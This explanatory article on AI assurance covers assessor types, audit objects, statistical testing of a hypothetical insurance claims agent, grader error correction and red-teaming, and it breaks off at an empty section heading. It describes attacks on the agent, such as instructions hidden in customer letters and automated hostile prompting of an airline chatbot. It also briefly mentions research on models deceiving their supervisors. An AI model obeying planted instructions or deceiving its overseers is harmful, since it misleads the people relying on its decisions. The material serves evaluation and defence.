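# AI assurance: the testing, evaluation and certification of AI products, and whether an independent industry will form

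## What AI assurance is

AI assurance is the work of measuring how far an AI system deserves trust and reporting the result to people who have to rely on it. The word comes from accountancy, and cyber security and quality management adopted it before AI did. *Introduction to AI Assurance* (2024), a guide from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), splits the work into three activities. An assessor measures the system by gathering data on how it performs and documents on how its makers designed and manage it. The assessor then evaluates that material against agreed benchmarks or rules, and communicates the findings in a report, on a dashboard or, in the longer run, through a certificate. The aim is what DSIT calls justified trust, meaning trust based on reliable evidence.

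Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, gives an example in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checking of AI. An insurer uses an AI agent (a system that works through a task in several steps instead of answering one question) to decide whether a customer's disputed claim is valid. No clean, ready-made test exists for such an agent. Suppose a software company built the agent on a large AI developer's general-purpose model and sold it to the insurer. The agent reads the policy, letters and photographs, then upholds or rejects the claim. The insurer's customers, board and regulator all have reason to ask whether the agent's decisions are good, but at present most of them would have to take somebody's word for it.

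### Assurance, advice and tools

DSIT says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". A standard is an agreed, published way of doing something. Without one, an assessor's judgement that a product is good enough is an opinion that the next assessor may not share. To check for bias, for example, people need to agree on what bias means, how to measure it, what the organisation is expected to do to control it, and how much is acceptable. Checking the claims agent would similarly require an agreed meaning of "wrongly rejected", a way to count such cases and a limit on their number.

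Applied strictly, this criterion excludes much of what is now called AI assurance. Chowdhury told Fathom that she helps the client define what "good" means in every engagement because clear standards are missing, and DSIT acknowledged in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) that technical standards for AI were still developing. A careful custom evaluation may be very useful to the insurer that commissions it, but it is less useful to an outsider, who cannot compare it with anyone else's results.

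People also confuse assurance with the software tools used for it. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) found that suppliers in the UK mainly sell two things: technical tools for assessing AI systems, and consulting, training and procedural help. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), which draws on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts, treats assurance as a process or service and "assurance tools" as something separate. Its examples of tools are a self-assessment tool from the UK government and dashboards that collect a company's data and automatically report on its regulatory compliance. A company that owns such a tool has not had its AI assured, much as a company that owns accounting software has not had its accounts audited. The software company may learn a lot about its agent by running such a tool, but the insurer's customers have nothing to rely on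 until somebody reports what the tests covered, how they worked and what the results were.

### Who does the assessing

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish for all kinds of testing and certification, sorts assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing being assessed. A first-party assessment comes from whoever provides the thing, as when the software company tests its own claims agent. It is still first-party if the company hires a consultant but keeps control of the work. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest, such as the insurer trying out the agent before buying it. ISO/IEC also puts regulators and consumer groups here, because they represent users' interests. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

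These labels depend on what is being assessed as well as on which firm assesses it. The insurer is a second party when it tests an agent it might buy, and a first party when it reviews its own claims service, which now includes the agent.

People in the AI field use the terms more loosely. Groves and colleagues call an assessor a second party if it has a contract with the assessed company, and a third party only if it has none. A laboratory that the software company pays to test its agent would then be a second party. Under the ISO/IEC definition the same laboratory can be a third party, because independence there means freedom from another organisation's control or authority. The ISO/IEC definition seems easier to work with because it separates control of the assessor from payment, which can be a concern even when the assessor is free of outside control.

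Definitions also differ on whether a first party can provide assurance. Fathom reserves the word for independent work, while DSIT includes checks by developers and by deployers, the organisations that put AI products to use. The wider usage reflects the fact that developers have the information about how they built and tested their systems. But members of the public in DSIT's focus groups cared as much about who did the checking as about how it was done, and they did not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive.

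### From standard to accreditation

Several steps lie between a standard and a certificate, and the words for them are not interchangeable.

The standard sets a requirement, for example that the agent may wrongly reject no more than a stated share of valid claims. A test determines some characteristic of the object by a set procedure. An assessor might run the agent on several hundred disputes that experienced claims handlers have already settled, and count how often its decisions differ from theirs. A benchmark is a ready-made test with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. Chowdhury argues in the Fathom essay that a benchmark is a test and not an evaluation, because a real evaluation defines its scope, chooses its methods, analyses the results and reports them. One of those methods may be red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail, for example by submitting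 forged receipts or hiding an instruction to the agent inside a letter.

An audit compares evidence with requirements fixed beforehand and ends in a finding on how far the object meets them. If the finding is positive, someone may formally state this, and ISO/IEC call the statement a declaration when the provider makes it and a certification when a third party does. Neither by itself gives the buyer a contractual or legal guarantee. "Conformity assessment" is the general term for showing that an object meets specified requirements, including both the maker's own checks and a third party's. An audit can also be done without certification. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) points out that certification needs predefined standards and institutions that protect the integrity of the process, and that an audit may have neither.

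Accreditation applies to the assessor. In the UK, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) grants it after checking that an organisation can test, inspect or certify competently, impartially and consistently. UKAS does not examine the claims agent. It also cannot accredit firms that sell "assurance as a service", helping clients set up good governance, because it may also have to review those clients' own services. DSIT describes this as a conflict of interest.

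Certification can apply to a person, a process or a product, so an AI product assessed by a certified auditor using a certified method is not necessarily certified itself. Groves and colleagues use the term for the competence of individual professionals. In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT considered certifying people and assurance processes, such as a provider's method for a bias audit, but left certifying AI products out of scope.

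### Four things an assessor can assess

An assessor could examine four main things, which in the claims example are spread across three companies.

One is the model, the trained component that turns an input into an output. DSIT gives GPT-4 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as the product that ran on it. An assessor of the model beneath the claims agent would measure general characteristics, such as how well it performs across many tasks, how often it produces falsehoods, how it copes with odd or hostile inputs, and whether an outsider can extract personal data from it. Mökander and colleagues, who proposed separate audits for models, for applications and for the governance of the companies that build the models, would give this assessor the same access to the model and its training data as the developer has. They also show how little a good score may carry over, using TruthfulQA, a benchmark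 of 817 questions across 38 domains. A high score for truthfulness on it does not imply that the model will be truthful in a specialised field such as home insurance.

Customers deal with the finished product in its setting. To assess it, the assessor examines the agent together with its instructions, its access to the insurer's files and its route to human staff, using the kinds of dispute this insurer receives. Mökander and colleagues divide the task in two. The assessor checks that the product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses its underlying model was meant for, and then studies how its outputs affect different groups of people, both before and after release. For the insurer's agent, the assessor asks whether it rejects valid claims, whether it does so more often when the customer writes poor English, and whether doubtful cases reach a person. Much of this requires only inputs and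 outputs, so the assessor needs less access than for the model, but the work requires someone who knows insurance. Results also depend on the setting. Chowdhury remarks that selling the same product to under-18s instead of adults "will completely change the game".

The third object is a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation runs its work. An assessor of the insurer's management system would ask who is responsible for the agent's mistakes, whether anyone assessed the risks before switching it on, what the insurer does when the software company ships an update, and whether complaints reach a person with the power to act. The assessor relies largely on documents and interviews. A management system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for such routines but no maximum error rate, so an insurer could satisfy it while its agent gets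 a fair number of disputes wrong. Good routines do make the insurer more likely to notice these errors.

The last object of assurance is a company's safety practices, which matter most for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors with deep access to non-public information verify whether such a company's safety and security claims are true. The auditors would also evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. In the claims example, they would audit the company that made the underlying model. They would examine whether thieves could steal the model, whether the company really ran the safety tests it reports, how it uses unreleased models internally, and who can stop a release. Brundage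 and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the frontier model or system it relies on.

A company's management system is hard to separate from its safety practices, and Mökander and colleagues cover much of both under "governance audits". Assessments of the two differ mainly in what they check. An assessor of a management system checks whether the organisation has the required processes and follows them. The auditors Brundage and colleagues describe would also check whether particular claims are true and whether the precautions are adequate. At the highest level of scrutiny, they would try to rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues propose this level but say it is not yet feasible.

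The phrase "AI audit" is therefore ambiguous. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN calls it "semantically charged" in the Fathom essay and complains that people usually don't describe clearly what is being audited. A governance audit, he says, involves fundamentally different activities from a check for unintended bias. Researchers also define the word differently. Groves and colleagues note that people often use "audit" as a synonym for assurance in general. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) restricts "audit" to examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for those plus examinations of process. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as an examination of an organisation, including its records, technologies and claims.

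If the software company's brochure describes the claims agent as "independently audited", the auditor might have tested the agent on real disputes, checked the underlying model for bias, or read the company's risk policy. The description would be accurate in each case, but only testing on real disputes would give much evidence of whether the next customer will get a fair decision. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a part, such as one component tested in isolation, as if it were enough to judge the whole. A reader can guard against this error by asking what the auditor examined and against which criteria.

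### What the field borrows from accountants and product testers

Much of this vocabulary comes from older trades. Before the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, investors in the United States had no standardised way to verify what companies said about their finances. The system they now rely on (common accounting principles, licensed accountants, an oversight board, rules on independence) took decades and several scandals to build. Product safety has its own system, which includes the Underwriters Laboratories mark on a toaster. Fathom argues that this institutional structure transfers well to AI but that the technical methods largely do not. Parts of the structure are still being built for AI. In the UK, a consortium under BCS, the chartered institute for IT, has the task of writing a code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assurance. *One year on*, from the technology trade association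 techUK, describes both as work in progress. AI assurance may also inherit a problem from accounting that Brundage and colleagues list as the "expectations gap", in which the public believes that an audit guarantees more, such as the absence of fraud, than the auditor undertook to establish.

AI assurance differs from financial auditing and product safety testing in what it examines. A financial auditor works on a fixed set of books for a period that is over, and a toaster that is safe one day will generally be safe the next. The claims agent may give two different answers to the same file, and it may behave differently next month because the software company rewrote its instructions or the model's developer changed the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state its assumptions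 and to lapse automatically when one of them stops holding. For the claims agent, the report would name the model version, the agent's instructions and the kinds of dispute covered, and it would expire when any of these changed.

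## How AI products are tested before release, and how this differs from ordinary software testing

Ordinary software testing checks a program against a specification of what it should do. Suppose an insurer's payment program must subtract the excess, the part of a loss that the customer bears. For a loss of £1,200 and an excess of £250, it should return £950. A tester writes those inputs and the expected output into an automated test, which the program passes only if it returns £950. Testers write such tests for single functions (unit tests), for parts working together (integration tests) and for the whole program (system tests). In regression testing, they rerun these tests whenever somebody changes the code, to catch anything that has stopped working.

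Passing such tests has never proved a program free of faults, because testers try only some of the possible inputs. A pass is still good evidence that the program works, because somebody decided the right answer beforehand, the program normally returns the same output each time, and it stays the same until somebody changes it. None of these conditions fully holds for the claims agent.

### Where the ordinary method breaks down

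Nobody can write a full specification for the claims agent. The policy wording covers part of the job, but a requirement such as "weigh all the evidence fairly" cannot be turned into a list of inputs and outputs. Many disputes also lack a single right answer. Two experienced claims handlers may disagree about whether a pipe burst suddenly or leaked for months, and two rejection letters can use different words and be equally good. Software engineers call whatever supplies the right answer a test oracle, and they call the lack of one the test-oracle problem. Testers can check the payment program by comparing two numbers, but to check the letters they need to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. The best automatic tools for this are language models, which are prone to the same kinds of mistake as the agent under test.

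The agent can also produce different outputs from the same input. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, though evaluators can turn this off in many models by setting the temperature parameter to zero. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did so wherever the models allowed it and still got different outcomes from identical tasks. They mention causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and server load.

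The payment program accepts a few numbers within a known range, while customers can send the agent any letter or photograph. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models did worse when the researchers rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning, although most handled simulated technical faults well, such as a tool that stopped responding. Some customers will also try to deceive the agent, which requires no programming skill because the agent takes its input in plain English.

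An update to the underlying model may also alter the agent's decisions, even if the software company has not changed its own code.

Finally, an agent works in steps, and errors build up. Suppose the claims agent takes 20 steps to settle a dispute, such as finding the policy, reading each document and checking dates, and each step is 99% reliable and independent of the others. The chance that all 20 go right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one dispute in five contains a mistake. For 99% reliability over the whole task, each step would have to be about 99.95% reliable. Real steps are not independent, because the agent may notice and repair an early mistake, or a misread policy at step two may ruin every later step. Testers therefore can't just multiply the scores of the steps, and have to run whole tasks as well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring all of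 the agent's actions as well as its final result, since an agent can reach the right decision by a method that would fail next time.

This is expensive, and outside assessors often can't do it. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that agents are the hardest systems to test because they can encounter so many different situations. If the company hasn't built a way to run repeatable tests, he said, an external auditor can only red-team the agent, or test small components and judge from the combined results that it is "probably safe to use".

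### Ordinary tests that still apply

Much of an AI product is ordinary software. The code around the model fetches files, confirms the customer's identity, calculates payments and sends letters, and testers can check all of it in the usual way. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority for products built on large language models (LLMs), describes its tests as a complement to unit, integration and system testing. ISO's first specification on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025), similarly applies an existing family of software-testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI, and has testers choose their techniques according to the system's risks.

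For the claims agent, exact tests can establish that the payment code refuses any sum above the policy limit, that the agent has no access to other customers' files, and that a failed database query produces an error message. The software company therefore has good reason to put its hard limits in ordinary code rather than in the model's written instructions, because a limit in code can be tested with a clear pass or fail, while tests of an instruction only estimate how often the model will follow it.

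Testers can also examine a product's components. IMDA describes two ways to do this, which resemble familiar engineering practice: testing a component alone, or removing it and comparing the product's results with and without it. This can expose faults that a correct answer hides, such as the retrieval of irrelevant documents. If the claims agent upholds the right claims but cites the wrong clauses, a score based only on its decisions will overstate its performance.

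### Deciding what counts as failure

Before running the claims agent, the tester lists the harms it could cause. IMDA groups the common risks of such products under inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. For the claims agent, the list would include rejecting a valid claim, paying an invalid one, making more mistakes with some groups of customers than with others, showing one customer's file to another, and obeying an instruction hidden in a document. The tester then rates each harm by severity and likelihood. A harm is more likely if the agent's decisions take effect without a person's approval, or if the agent makes too many decisions for staff to review properly.

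Next, somebody has to set a limit on how often each failure may happen. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical procedure for certifying AI systems, treats this as a normative decision that the responsible authority must make before any technical work starts. It compares this decision to one in aviation, where the target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours came from decades of expert deliberation and could not have been calculated. IMDA also wants the limit set before testing, so that nobody changes it after seeing the results.

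Where no law or regulation sets a figure, IMDA suggests comparing the product with its previous version, with similar products, or with the people who did the job before. If a senior panel reviewed past decisions by the insurer's staff and found 5% of them wrong, the insurer might require the agent to get no more than 5% of disputes wrong.

An average like this treats all errors alike. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* points out that most agent failures tend to be harmless, but a few are catastrophic. IMDA handles the serious ones with what it calls hard gates, which are limits a product must meet whatever its overall score. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, works this way. Its default pass mark is 95% safe responses over a suite of 1,600 prompts, but a single high-stakes failure, such as harmful specialist advice, calls for investigation regardless of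 the score. For the claims agent, the insurer might allow no disclosure of another customer's data in any test. IMDA acknowledges that a product that passes such a gate may still fail in rare cases later.

### Building the test cases

Once the limits are fixed, the evaluators need disputes to test on. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union, has published guidance for third-party evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises them to write down exactly what they want to measure, justify why a given test measures it, and match the conditions of real use as far as is practical. A multiple-choice exam in insurance law would therefore be a poor test of the claims agent. Whole files from past disputes, with their blurred photographs and missing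 receipts, would be better.

Claims handlers have to take part, because they know which disputes are typical and which are dangerous to get wrong. Their answers also serve as the test oracle, so errors in them can distort the results. One of the benchmarks Rabanser and colleagues used, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, the agents' accuracy rose significantly and their stated confidence matched their results better, since an agent that is confidently right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. An insurer could reduce the problem by having two handlers settle each test dispute separately and a third resolve their disagreements. If the handlers still can't agree, there is no clear standard for calling an answer to that dispute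 wrong, and the evaluators should probably report it separately.

To estimate how often the agent will err in use, the evaluators need something close to a random sample of the disputes the insurer expects to receive. Existing collections seldom provide one. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which describes how to model the conditions an AI system will meet and draw tests from them, warns that existing test cases often follow a different distribution. An insurer's archive of appeals, for instance, probably contains too many hard disputes. The evaluators need to build a separate set for rare and severe situations and score it on its own, because mixing it into the random sample would distort the estimated error rate.

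Testing for bias requires further cases. IMDA recommends comparing error rates across groups of customers, and changing one attribute while keeping the rest of the file the same. Evaluators might put a different name on a claim, or rewrite a fluent letter in poor English, and see whether the decision changes. This avoids part of the oracle problem, because the decision should not depend on the customer's name even if nobody is sure whether the claim is valid.

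### How many cases are enough

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These samples are enough to expose common faults but give only a rough estimate of how often those faults occur.

Suppose the agent decides 180 of 200 independent disputes correctly, a success rate of 90%. The standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 200, or about 2.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, about ±4 points, so the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%. With 50 disputes, the margin would be about ±8 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of disputes, so halving it takes four times as many. A test of 200 disputes is too small to reliably distinguish an agent that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 92% of the time.

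Rare failures need another calculation, because the test may not find any. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials produce no failures is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to AI safety tests and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

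| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | about 30,000 |

If evaluators find no leaks of customer data in 300 disputes, they can conclude only that leaks happen in fewer than 1% of disputes. An insurer with 50,000 disputes a year could still have almost 500 leaks. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the evaluators would need 30,000 disputes without a leak. At 20 minutes each, checking them would take a claims handler 10,000 hours.

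Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. A footnote in IMDA's guidelines puts the number at roughly 10,000, but that many prompts have only a 63% chance of producing even one such failure. Widely used public tests also have too few prompts to detect rare failures reliably. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that a model which produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a suite of 313 prompts. The largest of the eight suites it reviews has 2,100 prompts, too few to rule out that rate at 95% confidence.

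Even a few failures quickly raise the number of trials required. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for assessing systems that learn by trial and error, showing a failure rate below 5% at the looser standard of 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary software. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it takes about three billion runs without a failure to show, by sampling alone, that a program fails less than once in a billion runs. But engineers can also reason about an ordinary program's code. If they can prove that it behaves correctly on all but a thousandth of its expected inputs, they need to sample only the remainder, which takes about three million runs. Nobody has a comparable proof of how a large language model will judge a customer's letter, so evaluators have to rely on sampling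 for the model's part of the product.

These figures hold only if the trials come from the same mix of disputes as real use and are independent, so 300 rewordings of one dispute do not count as 300 trials. The margin of error also does not account for differences between the test and later use, which are a separate and harder problem.

### Running each case more than once

Because the agent's output varies, the insurer needs to run each dispute several times to tell which disputes the agent finds hard and how much its results vary on the same dispute. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the same Princeton University group's response to draft US testing guidance, explains that two agents may both be right 90% of the time, while one always fails on the same tenth of tasks and the other fails on different tasks in each run.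 An operator can identify the tasks the first agent fails and send them to a person, but the second agent has no fixed set of such tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues turn this into a score. For each task, they double the share of successful runs, subtract one and square the result, then average over all tasks. The score measures consistency, not skill, so a task scores 1 whether the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes out of five score only 0.36. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each run will get the same dispute right in all five runs only 59% of the time.

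Repeating runs does not replace collecting more disputes. Five runs of 200 disputes give 1,000 results, but if the agent always fails on the same 20 disputes, the extra runs add no information about the overall failure rate and the margin stays at ±4 points. Treating the results as 1,000 independent cases would wrongly narrow it to ±2 points. For runs whose results are neither identical nor independent, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends generalised linear mixed models, which separate sources of variation and estimate how difficult each test item is. In tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method in many cases measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

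Results so far suggest that more capable models are not necessarily more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose considerably, while their overall measure of reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. This evidence comes from two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, so it may not carry over to insurance, but it gives the insurer a reason to measure consistency directly rather than infer it from a model's general reputation.

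The researchers also had the agents rate their own confidence after each task. These ratings matter for a common design in which the agent decides the easy disputes and passes doubtful ones to staff. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that when they claimed 80% confidence, they were right about 80% of the time. But the design depends on the agent being more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Recent models had generally improved at this on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some had got worse. If the claims agent is equally sure of its good and bad decisions, passing the doubtful ones to staff will catch few of its errors.

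### Grading the results

There are broadly three ways to mark the agent's work. Rules written in code can check whether the decision matches the handlers' and whether the payment is right to the penny. They are cheap and give the same mark every time, but they can't judge whether a letter explains a rejection fairly. Claims handlers can judge this, but they are slow and fairly expensive. The third option is another language model that marks the work against written criteria, known as an LLM-as-a-judge.

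Model graders make large tests affordable, and they can read the full record of what an agent did. Rabanser and colleagues used one to search τ-bench conversations for broken rules and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, though the newest models broke far fewer rules overall. But IMDA warns that model graders may give higher marks to longer answers or different marks to the same answer. NAAIMES therefore wants evaluators to check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample.

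The same check lets the evaluators correct the grader's errors. It yields two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of the agent's real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of its good decisions that the grader passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. They state it for the share of correct answers, and it takes the same form for failures:

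true failure rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 8% of the claims agent's decisions as wrong, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The formula puts the true error rate at 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. Among 1,000 decisions, then, about 35 are wrong, and the grader flags 32 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 965 correct decisions, or about 48. So most of the apparent failures are the grader's mistakes, and even a flawless agent would appear to fail about 5% of the time.

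The correction brings the estimate below the insurer's 5% limit, but the corrected figure is still uncertain because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Suppose the evaluators ran 1,000 disputes and had people check the grader on 200 good decisions and 200 bad ones. The 95% interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would then run from zero to about 7%, so the insurer still couldn't say that the agent meets the limit. Running ten times as many disputes would narrow the interval only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from the grader's false alarms. Having people check more good decisions would help more. Lee and colleagues propose checking a small pilot batch first and using it to decide how to divide the remaining human effort.

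A grader's error rates may differ between agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that evaluators need to justify using one set of human checks for several models, and that when two models score almost the same, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead. If the software company replaces the model in the claims agent, and the new model writes more persuasive rejection letters, the same grader may miss more mistakes.

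### Red-teaming

The test cases so far cover harms that somebody thought of in advance. Red-teaming is a way to find the rest, and it also works better than a fixed list of questions for attacks that unfold over several messages. IMDA recommends choosing the attackers according to the aim. People who know how to mislead language models are best for hostile attacks, insurance specialists for harms specific to insurance, and ordinary customers for misunderstandings that no expert would think of. Besides trying forged receipts and hidden instructions, the team might appeal the same rejection ten times in slightly different words.

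Software can do part of this. In a pilot that IMDA describes, the testing company Prism Eval attacked AskMax, the customer-service chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport. Its tool wrote hostile prompts, scored the chatbot's replies with a model grader and kept refining the prompts, looking for six kinds of bad behaviour, including misinformation and help with illegal activities. Automated attackers can try far more variations than people. IMDA still advises having people review samples of the scores, because model graders may not judge subjective harms well enough.

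A red team's results do not estimate how often a product fails in ordinary use, because the attackers choose inputs they expect to work. If 50 of 500 attacks succeed, it does not follow that the agent mishandles 10% of claims. Nor would a tenth of real attacks necessarily succeed, since customers can copy a trick that works, and one forum post could make a rare failure common. The insurer should therefore treat a successful attack with serious consequences as a defect to repair, as a security team would, and not count it against the 5% allowance. If the attackers find nothing, the value of that result depends on who they were, what access they had and how long they tried.

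### The release decision and retesting

*Bounding the Black Box* proposes a strict rule under which a system passes only if the upper end of the statistical range for its failure rate, and not just the observed rate, is within the limit. Uncertainty therefore counts against the company that wants to release the product. To show a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence and an error-free grader, an agent tested on 200 disputes can get at most four wrong, or 2%. An agent whose true error rate is 4% meets the limit but would usually fail this test, and the software company would need a much larger sample to show it.

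A company can release an AI product for restricted use. The Princeton researchers argue that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work, but not to act alone. The insurer could first let the claims agent draft decisions for its handlers, or let it decide only small claims. IMDA accepts that an organisation may relax a limit after testing if it adds a safeguard of this kind and documents the evidence for doing so. If the insurer looks through the results, finds that the agent did well on travel claims and releases it for those alone, some of that performance may be luck. The insurer would need to test the agent on a fresh set of travel disputes to confirm it.

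Tests before release show how one version of a product behaved at one time. IMDA recommends retesting on a schedule, after complaints that reveal a gap in the tests, and after any significant change to the model, its instructions or the systems it connects to. A small part of the original tests may be enough for a routine review, but a change of model calls for running the same tests again.

These reruns are the AI counterpart of regression tests, but their results are harder to interpret. In ordinary software, a test that passed yesterday and fails today usually points to a fault in the latest change. If the claims agent decides one dispute differently, the difference may be due to chance. Even a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, measured on two separate sets of 200 disputes, could be due to chance. Using the same disputes before and after the update makes real changes easier to detect.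 But if the software company keeps adjusting the agent until it does well on those disputes, the score will rise faster than the agent improves, so an evaluator also needs some disputes that the company has never seen.

### Standards and guidance for testing

Published guidance now covers most of this procedure, but much of that guidance is new or unfinished. The ISO/IEC specification that adapts software-testing standards to AI appeared in November 2025, and ISO still lists another part of the same series, on verification and validation, as a draft. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by the testing company SGS, presents the series as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard.

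In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on several documents about AI testing. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from January 2026, covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The Princeton researchers were commenting on this draft. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft published in August 2026, sets out a four-stage method for organisations that need to assemble a custom assessment from several tests, which is closer to what the claims agent requires. NIST is also preparing a general text on AI testing for standards bodies to develop further, which it listed as being at the outline stage.

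Testing guidance is weakest for agents. NAAIMES leaves them out of its guidance, along with red-teaming and the interpretation of results, and refers evaluators to other sources, including the work of Rabanser and colleagues. IMDA lists testing methods for agents among its future work. An assessor of the claims agent would have to combine general guidance with research papers and its own judgement, and another assessor might combine them differently.

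The documents also give much more guidance on how to test than on what result is good enough. IMDA states that no baseline can apply to all products and that each organisation must set its own. One insurer could therefore release a claims agent that another would reject, even if both followed the same guidance with equal care.

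## Who provides AI assurance and who buys it

The guidance leaves so much to judgement that the result of an assessment depends partly on who does it. If the software company or the insurer looked for help assessing the claims agent, it would find accountants, certification companies, specialist auditors, software vendors and research groups. These providers use the word "assurance" for rather different products.

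### The providers

Accounting and compliance firms that audit accounts, data security and other controls have moved into AI. A-LIGN is one example, and PwC launched Assurance for AI in the UK in 2025. Such firms typically examine documents, interview staff and deliver a report or certificate, which the assessed company pays for so that it can show its customers. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN told Fathom that a "pay-for-play business" will always look less than impartial, so he wants accreditors to supervise the auditors. These firms know how to weigh evidence and take responsibility for a written opinion, but Fathom argues that knowledge of how AI systems fail mostly belongs to a different community of researchers and engineers.

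Testing and certification companies such as BSI, SGS and UL already test products and certify organisations in many industries. BSI, the UK's national standards body, also sells a service that examines an AI system's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that it performs as intended. BSI takes its methods for measuring bias from an ISO/IEC document so that its audits are consistent and repeatable. Companies like these start with an advantage, because members of the public in DSIT's focus groups judged technology by brand familiarity, word of mouth and certification marks rather than by how it had been tested.

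Specialist AI auditors include BABL AI and Humane Intelligence. Developers and deployers hire them to assess systems that no standard test fits. Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence described to Fathom a car-industry client that feared its AI system would distract drivers. Her company had to define "distracted driving" in measurable terms before it could test the system. Humane Intelligence also directs clients to existing tools, since a manager at a large company whose job isn't AI evaluation may not know about them.

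Some companies sell testing software. One is Prism Eval, whose tool attacked the Changi Airport chatbot. Customers usually pay for access and run the tests themselves, so repeating them after every update is cheap. They get scores and logs, which may be excellent or worthless depending on what the tool measures. In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

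A few research groups evaluate frontier models. METR, a non-profit in California, measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete on their own, and whether they could do serious damage. It is funded mainly by donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to models and computing credits. Apollo Research, which began in London in 2023 as a non-profit, tests whether models deceive the people who use or supervise them. Government institutes do similar work. None of these groups is likely to examine the claims agent, though their findings may be relevant to the model it runs on.

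Finally, developers and deployers employ their own testers. According to BCS, no single UK rule determines who within an organisation is responsible for AI assurance, and many organisations divide it among their risk, technology, legal, compliance and audit teams. In-house staff have the best access to the system and are there every day, so much of the testing described in the previous section would naturally fall to them. But their employer pays them and can overrule them, and outsiders can't easily tell when it has.

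According to DSIT, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators, found that larger providers tend to audit a system's whole life cycle and write recommendations for the client, while smaller ones tend to offer more hands-off governance audits. An insurer that hires a small specialist in the hope of closer technical scrutiny should therefore check that the contract covers it.

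### Testing firms with new owners

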